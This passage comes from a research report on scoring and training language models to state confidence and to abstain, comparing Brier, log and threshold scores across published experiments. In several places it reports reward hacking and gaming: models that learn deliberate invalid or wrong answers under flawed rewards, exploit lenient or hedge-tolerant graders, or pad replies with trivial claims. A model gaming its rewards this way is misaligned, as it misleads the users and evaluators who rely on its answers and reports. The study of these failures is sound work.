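Correctness minus the Brier score is thus both a threshold score and a proper score. Using it fixes how much each threshold counts, but a developer could choose other weights without losing either incentive.

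### Whether models learn deliberate errors

Damani and colleagues tested the problem with the log score on a guessing game with five options, each with a hidden probability. The model saw up to five earlier draws and had to predict the next one. When trained on correctness minus the log score, it learned to reply "−1", an invalid option, with 0% confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score instead, it kept making real predictions and got 34% right. The prompt told the model it could reply "−1" with 0% confidence if it was really unsure, so the strategy was easy to find. This failure didn't occur on HotpotQA, a reading test, where the log version got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

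Tan and colleagues ran a broader test with three small open models. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the original version, each question comes with ten passages, two of which are relevant. For the modified version, they removed two passages from every question, leaving a third of the questions with both relevant passages, a third with one and a third with neither. The grader marked abstentions as wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training with each reward.

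| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 67% | 42% | 66% | 42% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness − log score | 63% | 0% | 65% | 10% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 67% | 0% | 65% | 29% |
| Correctness − Brier score | 67% | 41% | 65% | 42% |
| BAS | 67% | 26% | 64% | 40% |

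The modified HotpotQA results match the theory closely. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on questions with both relevant passages, but from 21% to 10% on questions with neither. The model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong, as the hidden threshold of 0.5 would suggest.

The model's replies at the end of training show the same pattern. On one question, all eight of its attempts named the same production company, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, all eight were replies like "Unknown" or "Not provided", with 0% confidence. On a third, it declined to answer six times and made a fairly confident guess twice.

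A developer could easily miss this because overall accuracy might still rise during training, as the model gets better at the questions it attempts while abandoning the others. On DeepMath, both flawed rewards that included correctness drove accuracy to zero. This may be because the model got only 16% right before this training, so giving up on most questions would have increased its reward before it could learn to solve them.

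The log score can be safe in practice. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward of correctness minus 0.19 times the log score, and limited stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%. With those limits, the model never earns a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong. On all four datasets, accuracy was within about one percentage point of what training on correctness alone achieved.

Models don't always learn to make deliberate errors when doing so would raise their reward. Gemma 4 (E2B) got 42% of the modified HotpotQA questions right when it trained on correctness minus the log score, slightly more than the 40% it got from correctness alone. But it gave up on many questions when the Brier weight was 2. Qwen 3 (4B) gave up on fewer than 1% of DeepMath problems under either flawed reward. It solved 79% of them when it trained with the log score and 69% with the doubled Brier score,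 so giving up may have raised its reward on only a few problems. Damani and colleagues suspect that the data and model size both affect whether deliberate errors appear. The evidence comes from small models, and a more capable one might learn the strategy sooner or benefit from it less often.

A model may still avoid guessing even when its reward meets both conditions. The table shows how Qwen 3 responded to the modified HotpotQA questions that included neither relevant passage.

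| Training | Abstained | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 11% |
| Correctness only | 6% | 21% |
| Correctness − Brier score | 25% | 19% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 53% | 14% |
| Correctness − log score | 66% | 11% |

Correctness minus the Brier score didn't increase the model's abstentions, but it hardly reduced them either. A likely reason is that, under the p² formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns almost nothing. Such a guess earns about half as much under BAS, which may help explain why Qwen 2.5 reached only 26% on DeepMath with that reward. Tan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that severely punishing overconfidence favors low-confidence replies early in training. These are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

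Whether the remaining abstentions are a fault depends on how the model is used. When neither relevant passage was available, "not enough information" may have been the most helpful reply, but the grader marked it wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should give that reply with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence.

### Which rewards produce over- or underconfidence

Every reward that meets the conditions with a positive weight w makes the honest report best on average. But a model in training makes mistakes, and rewards differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Overstating p misleads users whose thresholds are just above p, and understating it misleads those whose thresholds are just below. Overstating therefore loses more if w is larger at high thresholds. For the museum question, stating either 80% or 40% instead of 60% loses 0.04 under the Brier score.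 Under BAS, stating 80% loses 0.077 and stating 40% loses 0.038.

Tan and colleagues tested a range of such rewards, from ones that put most of their weight on low thresholds to BAS, which puts the most weight on high ones. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA |
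| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 32 | 33 | 38 |
| Weight strongly toward low thresholds | 18 | 33 | 33 |
| Weight mildly toward low thresholds | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Even weight (correctness − Brier score) | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Weight mildly toward high thresholds | −4 | 11 | 16 |
| BAS | 1 | 11 | 18 |

Training on correctness alone left the models very overconfident, as expected, because that reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Moving weight away from the lowest thresholds greatly reduced overconfidence. Going beyond the even weighting of the Brier score changed little more, and Qwen 3 was slightly more overconfident with BAS than with the Brier version. For overconfidence, choosing among the last three rewards seems to matter much less than rewarding calibration at all. Correctness minus the Brier score looks like the safer default, because training with BAS gave poor accuracy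 on DeepMath.

Even a strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest confidence reports. In some of Tan and colleagues' first runs on modified HotpotQA, including one with correctness minus the Brier score, Qwen 2.5's average confidence stayed at about 10% while its accuracy kept improving. In one reply, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10. It had probably treated the scale of 0 to 100 as one of 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers reran the training.

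## Free-text answers: wording, graders and long responses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can give a probability for every option, and a proper score can use them all. But most questions people ask a chatbot have no list of options. The model can word the same fact in many ways, a grader has to decide whether the reply is right, and a long reply may contain both correct and incorrect claims.

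### One fact, many wordings

A language model assigns a probability to every string of text it could produce, so an evaluator might try to score those probabilities directly. But the probability of a string is not the probability of the answer it expresses. Suppose a model would reply to the museum question as follows:

| Reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "1932" | 0.20 |
| "1931" | 0.15 |
| "It opened in 1931." | 0.15 |
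| Other sentences that give 1931 | 0.30 |
| Replies that give other years | 0.20 |

The most probable string is "1932", although the model would answer 1931 three times as often as 1932. If the reference answer is "1931", the log score is −ln 0.15 = 1.90 for that exact string, but only 0.51 for the total probability of 1931 across all wordings. Most of the difference arises because the model often answers in full sentences.

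In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that threshold scoring avoids this problem because the grader only has to decide whether the reply is right, wrong or an abstention. There may be exponentially many ways to phrase a right answer, but the grader doesn't need the probability of any of them.

This is a good argument against scores that need a probability for every possible reply, but it doesn't apply to a single stated confidence in the answer the model has just given. That confidence covers every wording of the answer, and the grader only has to mark the answer right or wrong. The wording problem therefore gives neither approach an advantage on short questions.

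Free text also lets the model choose how specific to be. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. For the museum, "the 1930s" might have a 90% chance of being right when "1931" has 60%. If the grader accepts the decade, "the 1930s" has an expected score of 0.6 at t = 0.75, whereas a model choosing between "1931" and abstaining should abstain and score 0. Under correctness minus the Brier score, the expected score is 0.81 for the decade and 0.36 for the year. Both approaches reward vague answers if the grader accepts them, so the instructions should state how precise an answer must be.

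### Several answers with probabilities

To show the alternatives that a single confidence leaves out, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. If the model gives K answers, the reward is

number of right answers − (1/K) × Σ(qᵢ − correctnessᵢ)²,

where the sum covers all the answers. With K = 1, this is the correctness-minus-Brier reward from the previous section.

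With K = 3, an answer with probability p of being right and an honest confidence adds

p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3

to the expected reward. This is zero at p = 0 and rises with p, so the model should list its three most probable answers and gains nothing from deliberate errors. For the museum question, the list "1931, 60%; 1932, 10%; 1930, 5%" would earn about 0.62 on average if those confidences were accurate. The missing 25% covers all the years that aren't on the list.

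Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question on three datasets. In DDXPlus, the model gives possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and more than one can be correct. Their version of HotpotQA leaves out one or both of the relevant passages, and each question has one correct answer. MBPP has short programming tasks with many possible solutions. The table compares this model with another that was trained to give a single answer with a confidence, and that then answered each question three times. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces.

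| Dataset | Training | Right answers per set of three | Top answer right | Brier score of top answer | Tokens per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.24 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.24 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.16 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.22 | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
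| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.38 | 251 |

Training on lists produced more correct answers with less than half the text. But on the medical questions the top answer was correct less often, which matters if the user reads only the first diagnosis.

The confidences were also poor on HotpotQA. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, but the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%. Calibrated confidences would, on average, have left most of the probability for answers that weren't on the list. Puri and colleagues think the model had this tendency before training and didn't explore enough alternatives during training to lose it.

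Lists raise the wording problem again, because someone has to decide when two answers are the same. "TB" and "tuberculosis" shouldn't count as two diagnoses. Puri and colleagues compared programs by the structure of their code. They print three solutions to one task as an example of diversity, but two use the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths. The programming results may therefore overstate how many different solutions the model found.

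Even so, a list of possible answers with probabilities is the best format for questions like diagnostic ones, where the user needs to know what else to test for.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader marks a share r of right answers wrong and a share b of wrong answers right. An answer with probability p of being right then has a probability

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)b

of being marked right. If b = 0, then m can't be higher than 1 − r, however good the answer is.

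With r = 0.03, the maximum is 0.97. At t = 0.99, even an answer that is certain to be right has an expected score of 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2, so the model should abstain on every question.

At lower thresholds, the same error rate makes it worthwhile to be slightly too cautious. Answering pays when m > t, which means

p > (t − b)/(1 − r − b).

| Stated threshold | Threshold that gives the best measured score (r = 0.03, b = 0) |
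| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.515 |
| 0.75 | 0.773 |
| 0.9 | 0.928 |
| 0.95 | 0.979 |
| 0.99 | Never answer |

Lenient grading lowers the confidence at which a model should answer. With r = 0 and b = 0.1, a model graded at t = 0.5 should answer whenever p is above 0.44. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing.

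The same errors shift the best report under a proper score, because the score depends on whether the grader marks the answer right. The model should state m instead of p. With r = 0.03 and b = 0, this means stating 58.2% instead of 60% for the museum question, and 97% for an answer that is certain to be right. Under the Brier score, stating p instead of m adds only (p − m)² to the expected score, or 0.0003 and 0.0009 in these two cases. The increase can be larger under the log score, where stating 99.9% for the certain answer gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.13 for stating 97%.

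Grader error therefore distorts both approaches, but with a high threshold, even a small error rate can make it best for a model never to answer. Using stated probabilities doesn't fully avoid this problem, because a model that learns from the faulty grades to state at most 97% will never pass an external threshold of 99%.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them. With r = 0.03 and b = 0, lowering the penalty from 99 points to about 24 restores the intended threshold of 0.99, and dividing the learned confidences by 0.97 recovers the intended probabilities. Both corrections need a good estimate of r, which may differ between subjects and models.

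Moon measured how reliable such graders are on short factual questions. Moon labeled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. A Claude model labeled the same replies separately, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. The table shows how often each of three graders matched the final labels (right, wrong or abstained).

| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
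| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, the main grader | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Text-matching rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The text-matching rule checks whether the reply contains the reference answer or a listed alternative. The disputed replies are those on which the rule and the main grader disagreed, so the last column shows which was usually right in those cases, not how often either makes mistakes overall. A language model is the better grader of free text.

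The main grader's 97.1% comes from seven mismatches in 240 replies, which is consistent with a true mismatch rate of about 1% to 6%. The mismatch rate combines all kinds of grading error, so it isn't an estimate of r. But as an earlier section showed, an error rate of 1% is enough to cancel any gain from answering at t = 0.99. With graders of this quality, I would not use a threshold that high unless people check the answers marked wrong.

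A few grading errors can also decide a close comparison. One of Moon's tests used 500 questions to compare two ways of choosing when to answer. Changing about two grades per model would have erased the difference at t = 0.75.

### What counts as an abstention

Under threshold scoring, the grader must also decide whether the model abstained, which isn't necessary when the model states a probability. "I don't know" is easy to classify, but a reply that discusses the museum's history without giving a year is harder.

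Moon compared two ways to detect abstentions: a main grader that judged the content of the whole reply, and a text-matching rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. Across 12 models, the main grader classified 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions without such a declaration. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared.

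The choice of method can change a score a lot. The table shows how the two methods classified 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 at t = 0.75.

| | Rule: answer | Rule: abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main grader: answer | 234 | 64 |
| Main grader: abstention | 143 | 559 |

The model scored −0.23 using the main grader's verdicts and −0.54 using the rule. Nearly all of the gap came from how the two methods classified abstentions. When Moon made the model guess on the 143 questions in the lower left cell, only 18% of its answers were right, so counting those replies as answers deducted 3 points for most of them.

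Tan and colleagues also had to separate abstentions from replies stating that there wasn't enough information, so their grader labeled each reply "answer", "abstain" or "unanswerable". An "unanswerable" reply could be a polite way to decline, but it also makes a claim about the question that can be false.

Requiring a fixed phrase such as "I abstain" would make abstentions easy to identify, but Moon found that adding this requirement to the prompt also made models abstain far more often. Asking for a stated confidence avoids this problem if the model must always answer. The evaluator then looks for a number in the reply, which is simpler than identifying an abstention, although Moon still needed a rule for deciding whether "0.9" meant 90% or 0.9%.

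For short answers, I think a stated confidence is slightly easier to grade reliably. Threshold scoring also works well if t is no higher than about 0.9 and the evaluator checks a sample of the abstentions by hand.

### One error among twenty claims

Kalai and colleagues treat a reply containing many claims as an error if at least one is false, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it has. Suppose a short biography makes twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a model graded at t = 0.5 should abstain, although 19 of the claims would be right on average. At t = 0.9, each claim would need a 99.5% chance of being right for the model to answer.

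A stated confidence of 36% in the whole biography would be honest, but it wouldn't show the reader which claims to check. Scoring each claim separately is more useful under both approaches. For threshold scoring, leaving out a claim counts as abstaining on it. Suppose 12 of the claims have a 95% chance of being right and the other eight have a 50% chance. At t = 0.75, the expected results are:

| Claims included | Right | Wrong | Score |
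| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Only the 12 reliable ones | 11.4 | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The grader doesn't have to recognize an abstention here, because the doubtful claims don't appear. But the evaluator also needs to measure recall, the share of important facts that the reply includes. Otherwise, a reply that leaves out the main event of someone's life could score well.

Claim-level scoring has two other weaknesses. The total depends on how the grader divides the text, since "born in Leeds in 1931" could be one claim or two. A model can also raise its score by adding obvious facts, each of which earns a point under threshold scoring and improves the average Brier score if stated with 100% confidence. Both approaches therefore need a check that the claims are relevant.

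### Flagging doubtful claims or leaving them out

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model rated each sentence against evidence, and the reward was based on the average log score. The models also earned smaller rewards for informative and properly formatted replies.

This method flags wrong sentences instead of removing them. A false sentence earns the highest confidence reward when the model assigns it zero confidence, so only the other rewards discourage deliberate errors. With Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the method produced better-calibrated confidences than the alternatives on three sets of long questions. It was also 20 times as fast as methods that generate several replies and check whether they agree.

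Zhang and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In one, each model wrote and rated its own answer. In the other, every model rated the same fixed text, one sentence at a time. The second test makes the scores comparable and prevents a model from improving its score by writing sentences that are easy to rate.

The model's confidence is harder to interpret when a sentence can be partly right. The fact-checker's ratings also run from 0 to 10, and the best confidence to state under the log score is the average rating the model expects. A confidence of 5 could mean that the sentence is half right, or that it has an even chance of being entirely right. A reader might want to treat those two cases differently.

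The model in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists separate claims with a confidence for each, drops those below a cutoff, and writes the final answer from the rest. The answer also shows the confidence for each remaining claim.

In the last stage of training, each claim's score was its correctness minus 0.6, so a right claim scored 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. An omitted claim scored 0, which makes this a threshold score at t = 0.6. A reply that was irrelevant, impossible to verify or inconsistent with the model's own reasoning scored −1 overall, which prevented the model from gaining points with true but irrelevant statements.

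The table compares the share of correct claims under this method and an earlier one, which rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance but didn't train confidence. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Earlier method | Liu and Wang's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% |

Recall on a fourth benchmark stayed close to that of the original model, so the method didn't improve accuracy just by making the answers much less informative. Users can make the answers stricter by raising the cutoff, without retraining the model. But a third of the claims in the biographies were still wrong.

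The confidences were better for ranking claims than for telling a reader how reliable each one was. On FactBench, a right claim had a higher confidence than a wrong one 67% of the time, but the Brier score was 0.195. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, stating 84.4% for every claim would have given a better (lower) score of 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.13. Showing users these confidences could therefore mislead them, although dropping the claims with the lowest confidences would help.

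Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and confidence together, with a reward that added 1 minus the Brier score for each claim. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 90%. They blame the growing share of right claims during training and a learning signal that depended more on which claims the model made than on how well it rated them. The reward also gave the model no reason to leave out a doubtful claim, because a claim with probability p of being right, reported with honest confidence, earned an average of 0.4 + p², which is always positive. We therefore can't infer from this test how well a Brier reward would work if it kept the incentive to leave out doubtful claims.

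A third experiment shows that a strict limit on errors can remove most of a model's claims. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that adjusts its cutoff as it receives feedback, aiming to keep the error rate below a target. On 3,528 claims from short essays by GPT-5.4-nano, the method kept the error rate below 30% but retained only 31.8% of the claims.

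That experiment left some of the hardest parts of the problem unsolved. GPT-5.4-nano wrote, extracted and judged the claims, and the researchers excluded claims that the reference material neither supported nor contradicted. They also didn't turn the remaining claims back into readable answers, which matters because a sentence such as "She resigned for this reason" makes no sense if the reason is missing.

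On this evidence, threshold scoring of each claim, reported with recall, is the better way to grade a long answer that people will read as it stands, because it grades the text they see. A proper score is better for checking the confidences used to decide what to leave out, or for grading text that flags doubtful sentences for readers who will look them up. These experiments used different models and measures, so they don't settle whether flagging or omitting doubtful claims serves readers better.

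### "Probably 1931"

People usually express doubt in words, which neither proper scoring rules nor threshold scoring can score directly. "Probably 1931" doesn't include a probability, so the Brier score can't be calculated. Under threshold scoring with the SimpleQA grader, it gets the same result as "1931", so the model has no incentive to express doubt.

A grader creates a loophole if it marks a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but probably 1931" as right when the year is 1931 and as an abstention otherwise. The model then earns 1 point for a right guess and loses nothing for a wrong one, so it should guess at any p above 0. SimpleQA closes this loophole by counting a hedged error as an error. A text-matching rule like Moon's has a different flaw, which is that it treats any first sentence containing "not sure" as an abstention, even if the right answer follows. It would also count "the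 Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" as an abstention, because "unknown" is on its list of phrases.

An evaluator could translate the words into numbers by measuring how often answers with each phrase are right. This might achieve little for current hedging, judging by the figures from *Wrong with Confidence* in the first section, which imply that about 17% of answers were hedged. Using the measured accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers as the confidence for each group would give a Brier score of 0.239. Using the overall accuracy of about 56% for every answer would give 0.247, only 0.008 worse.

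Training could make hedges more informative. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that trained models to include phrases such as "I believe" in their answers. Zhang and colleagues chose numbers instead because software can easily read them and compare them with a threshold, and because adding a number after a sentence doesn't change its wording. But a number after every sentence would be tiresome in ordinary conversation, and Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases like "I would guess".

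Until such evaluations exist, the most practical way to grade hedged prose is to ask the model for a probability in a separate message and score it with a proper scoring rule. The evaluator can then check whether the hedged claims have low probabilities. The Brier score alone would miss the faulty wording of a model that writes "certainly" and then states 55%.

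## Whether models act on the confidence they state

If language models always acted on their stated confidence, an evaluator would need only one of the two tests. A model that states 60% for the museum question would answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.75, so an evaluator could calculate its score at every threshold from its stated confidences. Training a model to state better probabilities would also improve its decisions.

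In experiments, the link between a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer is much weaker than this. Some models state a confidence well below the threshold and answer anyway, while others state 90% or more and abstain even at a threshold of t = 0.5.

### Penalties that barely change behavior

In a test called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues asked ten models to give an answer and a confidence in the same reply. The prompt stated the points on the error-penalty scale, with L from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

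The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. At high penalties, their decisions to answer therefore conflicted with their stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, but it kept answering when the penalty L was 10 or more, which required at least 91% confidence to justify answering. Its decisions agreed with its stated confidence 0.5% of the time. Telling the models to abstain when their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

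The prompt may have contributed to this. Both versions told the models to "provide your best answer in your own words", which could be read as a request to answer regardless of the penalty. The models also had to work out the threshold from the points.

A model can act on its stated confidence and still decide poorly if it is overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions agreed with its stated confidence more often than GPT-5-mini's did (62% versus 26% at high penalties). But Gemini 2.5 Flash was more overconfident, so its confidence more often supported answering, and it lost more points.

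### Why an external threshold still lost points

Wang and colleagues then applied an external threshold to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Brier score | Score with own decisions | Score with external threshold |
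| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.485 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.516 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.332 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 0.783 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The external threshold helped all ten models, but all ten still scored below the always-abstain baseline of 0.

Overconfidence explains the remaining losses. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 40 of its 100 answers, and only 20 of those 40 are right. At L = 10 the threshold is 0.91, so the rule releases all 40. They earn 20 points and lose 200, for an average of −1.8 per question, or −0.16 on the scale in the table. The rule compares only the stated 95% with the threshold, even though the true figure is 50%. Gemini 3 Flash had this problem, with an average gap of 50 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy.

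GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because it seldom stated a confidence high enough to pass, so the rule withheld nearly all of its answers. Its gain of 0.684 came mostly from not answering.

External thresholds did better where confidence was more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash's calibration error was only about 0.07 at these penalties, and the threshold raised its score from −0.063 to 0.007.

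These results also show that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions. GPT-5-nano had the best Brier score of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, but three others scored higher when the models themselves decided whether to answer, mainly because those three could answer more questions correctly. GPT-5-nano's more accurate confidence didn't help because the model didn't act on it.

### Models that respond to the threshold but don't follow it

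Larger models can respond to a stated threshold. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with four leading models, described earlier, all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But Moon, who reproduces their scores at the two strictest thresholds, points out that every one was below the always-abstain baseline. (These are the scores without the consistency check.)

| Model | Score per question at t = 0.75 (L = 3) | Score per question at t = 0.9 (L = 9) |
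| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At t = 0.9, a model needs nine right answers to make up for each error. If Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the questions right, for example, its score of −1.50 would mean it got about 23% wrong and had fewer than three right answers per error. The models became more cautious, but not enough to make up for their errors.

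GPT-4o had the opposite problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*: it abstained too often. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and told it to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold set between 0% and 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to a fitted formula, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46% when its confidence in its answer was 80%, and at a threshold of about 10% when its confidence was 60%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered them all, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

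The prompt may have encouraged this caution, because it described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice, which sounds more useful than saying "I don't know".

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in two ways before offering models the option to abstain. One was the internal probability of the chosen option, adjusted to match the model's accuracy on other questions. The other was the model's own rating, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models they analyzed, each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects some, but far from all, of what drives its decision whether to abstain.

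They also tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between high- and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to new questions. The model abstained 28% of the time without this intervention, 67% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

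This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions for the comparison by subtracting the probability of the "abstain" option from the probability of the best answer. The pattern they added could therefore include a direct tendency to abstain.

Their results also depended on finding the right prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when they first gave it the option to abstain. The experiment shows that some prompts make models respond to a threshold, but it doesn't show that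 an ordinary prompt will.

### One line in the prompt

Moon measured how much of a model's abstention comes from the prompt's wording and how much from the threshold. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave the checkpoints 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' threshold instruction, then repeated the test with one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

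At t = 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect, as the table of abstention rates shows.

| Model | t = 0.5, no extra line | t = 0.9, no extra line | t = 0.5, extra line | t = 0.9, extra line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
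| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but average abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that already declines 93% of questions can't decline many more, but this doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which could have declined many more questions and whose abstention rates barely changed.

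A line that allowed the models to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, compared with 20% under the 75% rule alone. A high abstention rate can therefore come from a line that doesn't mention a threshold, and an evaluator who saw only the 91% figure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models were obeying a strict one.

A good threshold score can be misleading in the same way. The larger OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 per question at t = 0.75 without the extra line, well above the always-abstain baseline. But its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold (40% at t = 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9), and that rate happened to suit t = 0.75.

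### Checking individual decisions

If a model's estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the threshold, the model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon tested this at five thresholds without the extra line. On average, a checkpoint broke this rule on 13.5% of its questions, and the released OLMo 3 broke it on 40%.

Some of these reversals may be noise. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of them. The stated threshold could also have changed the model's estimate, but in either case a user couldn't rely on these decisions.

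Reversals were rare with the extra line, at 2% of questions, because the checkpoints declined almost everything. The released OLMo 3 abstained on 97% of questions at t = 0.5, which would be consistent if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. But in a separate test it stated a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, so for most questions it must have both abstained and stated high confidence.

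Moon also compared the models' decisions directly with their stated confidence, using the prompt without the extra line. Ten checkpoints had enough varied data for this comparison. They answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. The difference would have been 100 points if they had always followed their stated confidence. The 6-point difference disappeared when a text-matching rule was used as the grader.

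### Telling the model its probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave the model a prompt containing its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain.

When the probability is between 60% and 85%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. Moon's measure is 1 for a model that does this perfectly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The released OLMo 3 was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at a supplied probability of 55% when t = 0.5, and 68% when t = 0.9. Its effective threshold therefore rose by only 0.13 when the stated threshold rose by 0.40.

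Poor self-knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for OLMo 3. The result is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose decisions depended about as much on their own judgment of the answer as on the supplied number. The average also rose to 0.18 when Moon replaced the real question and answer with a mention of an unspecified quiz question. Some models may be able to apply the rule in the abstract but not to a specific answer.

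Larger models did better on this test, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But these are the two models whose abstention rose by only about 3 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. They didn't compare the two numbers when they had to supply one themselves, even though they were able to make such comparisons.

### Rewards for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve decisions with a fuller prompt in *I-CALM*. The prompt asked for a confidence, announced the points for each outcome and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. When a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

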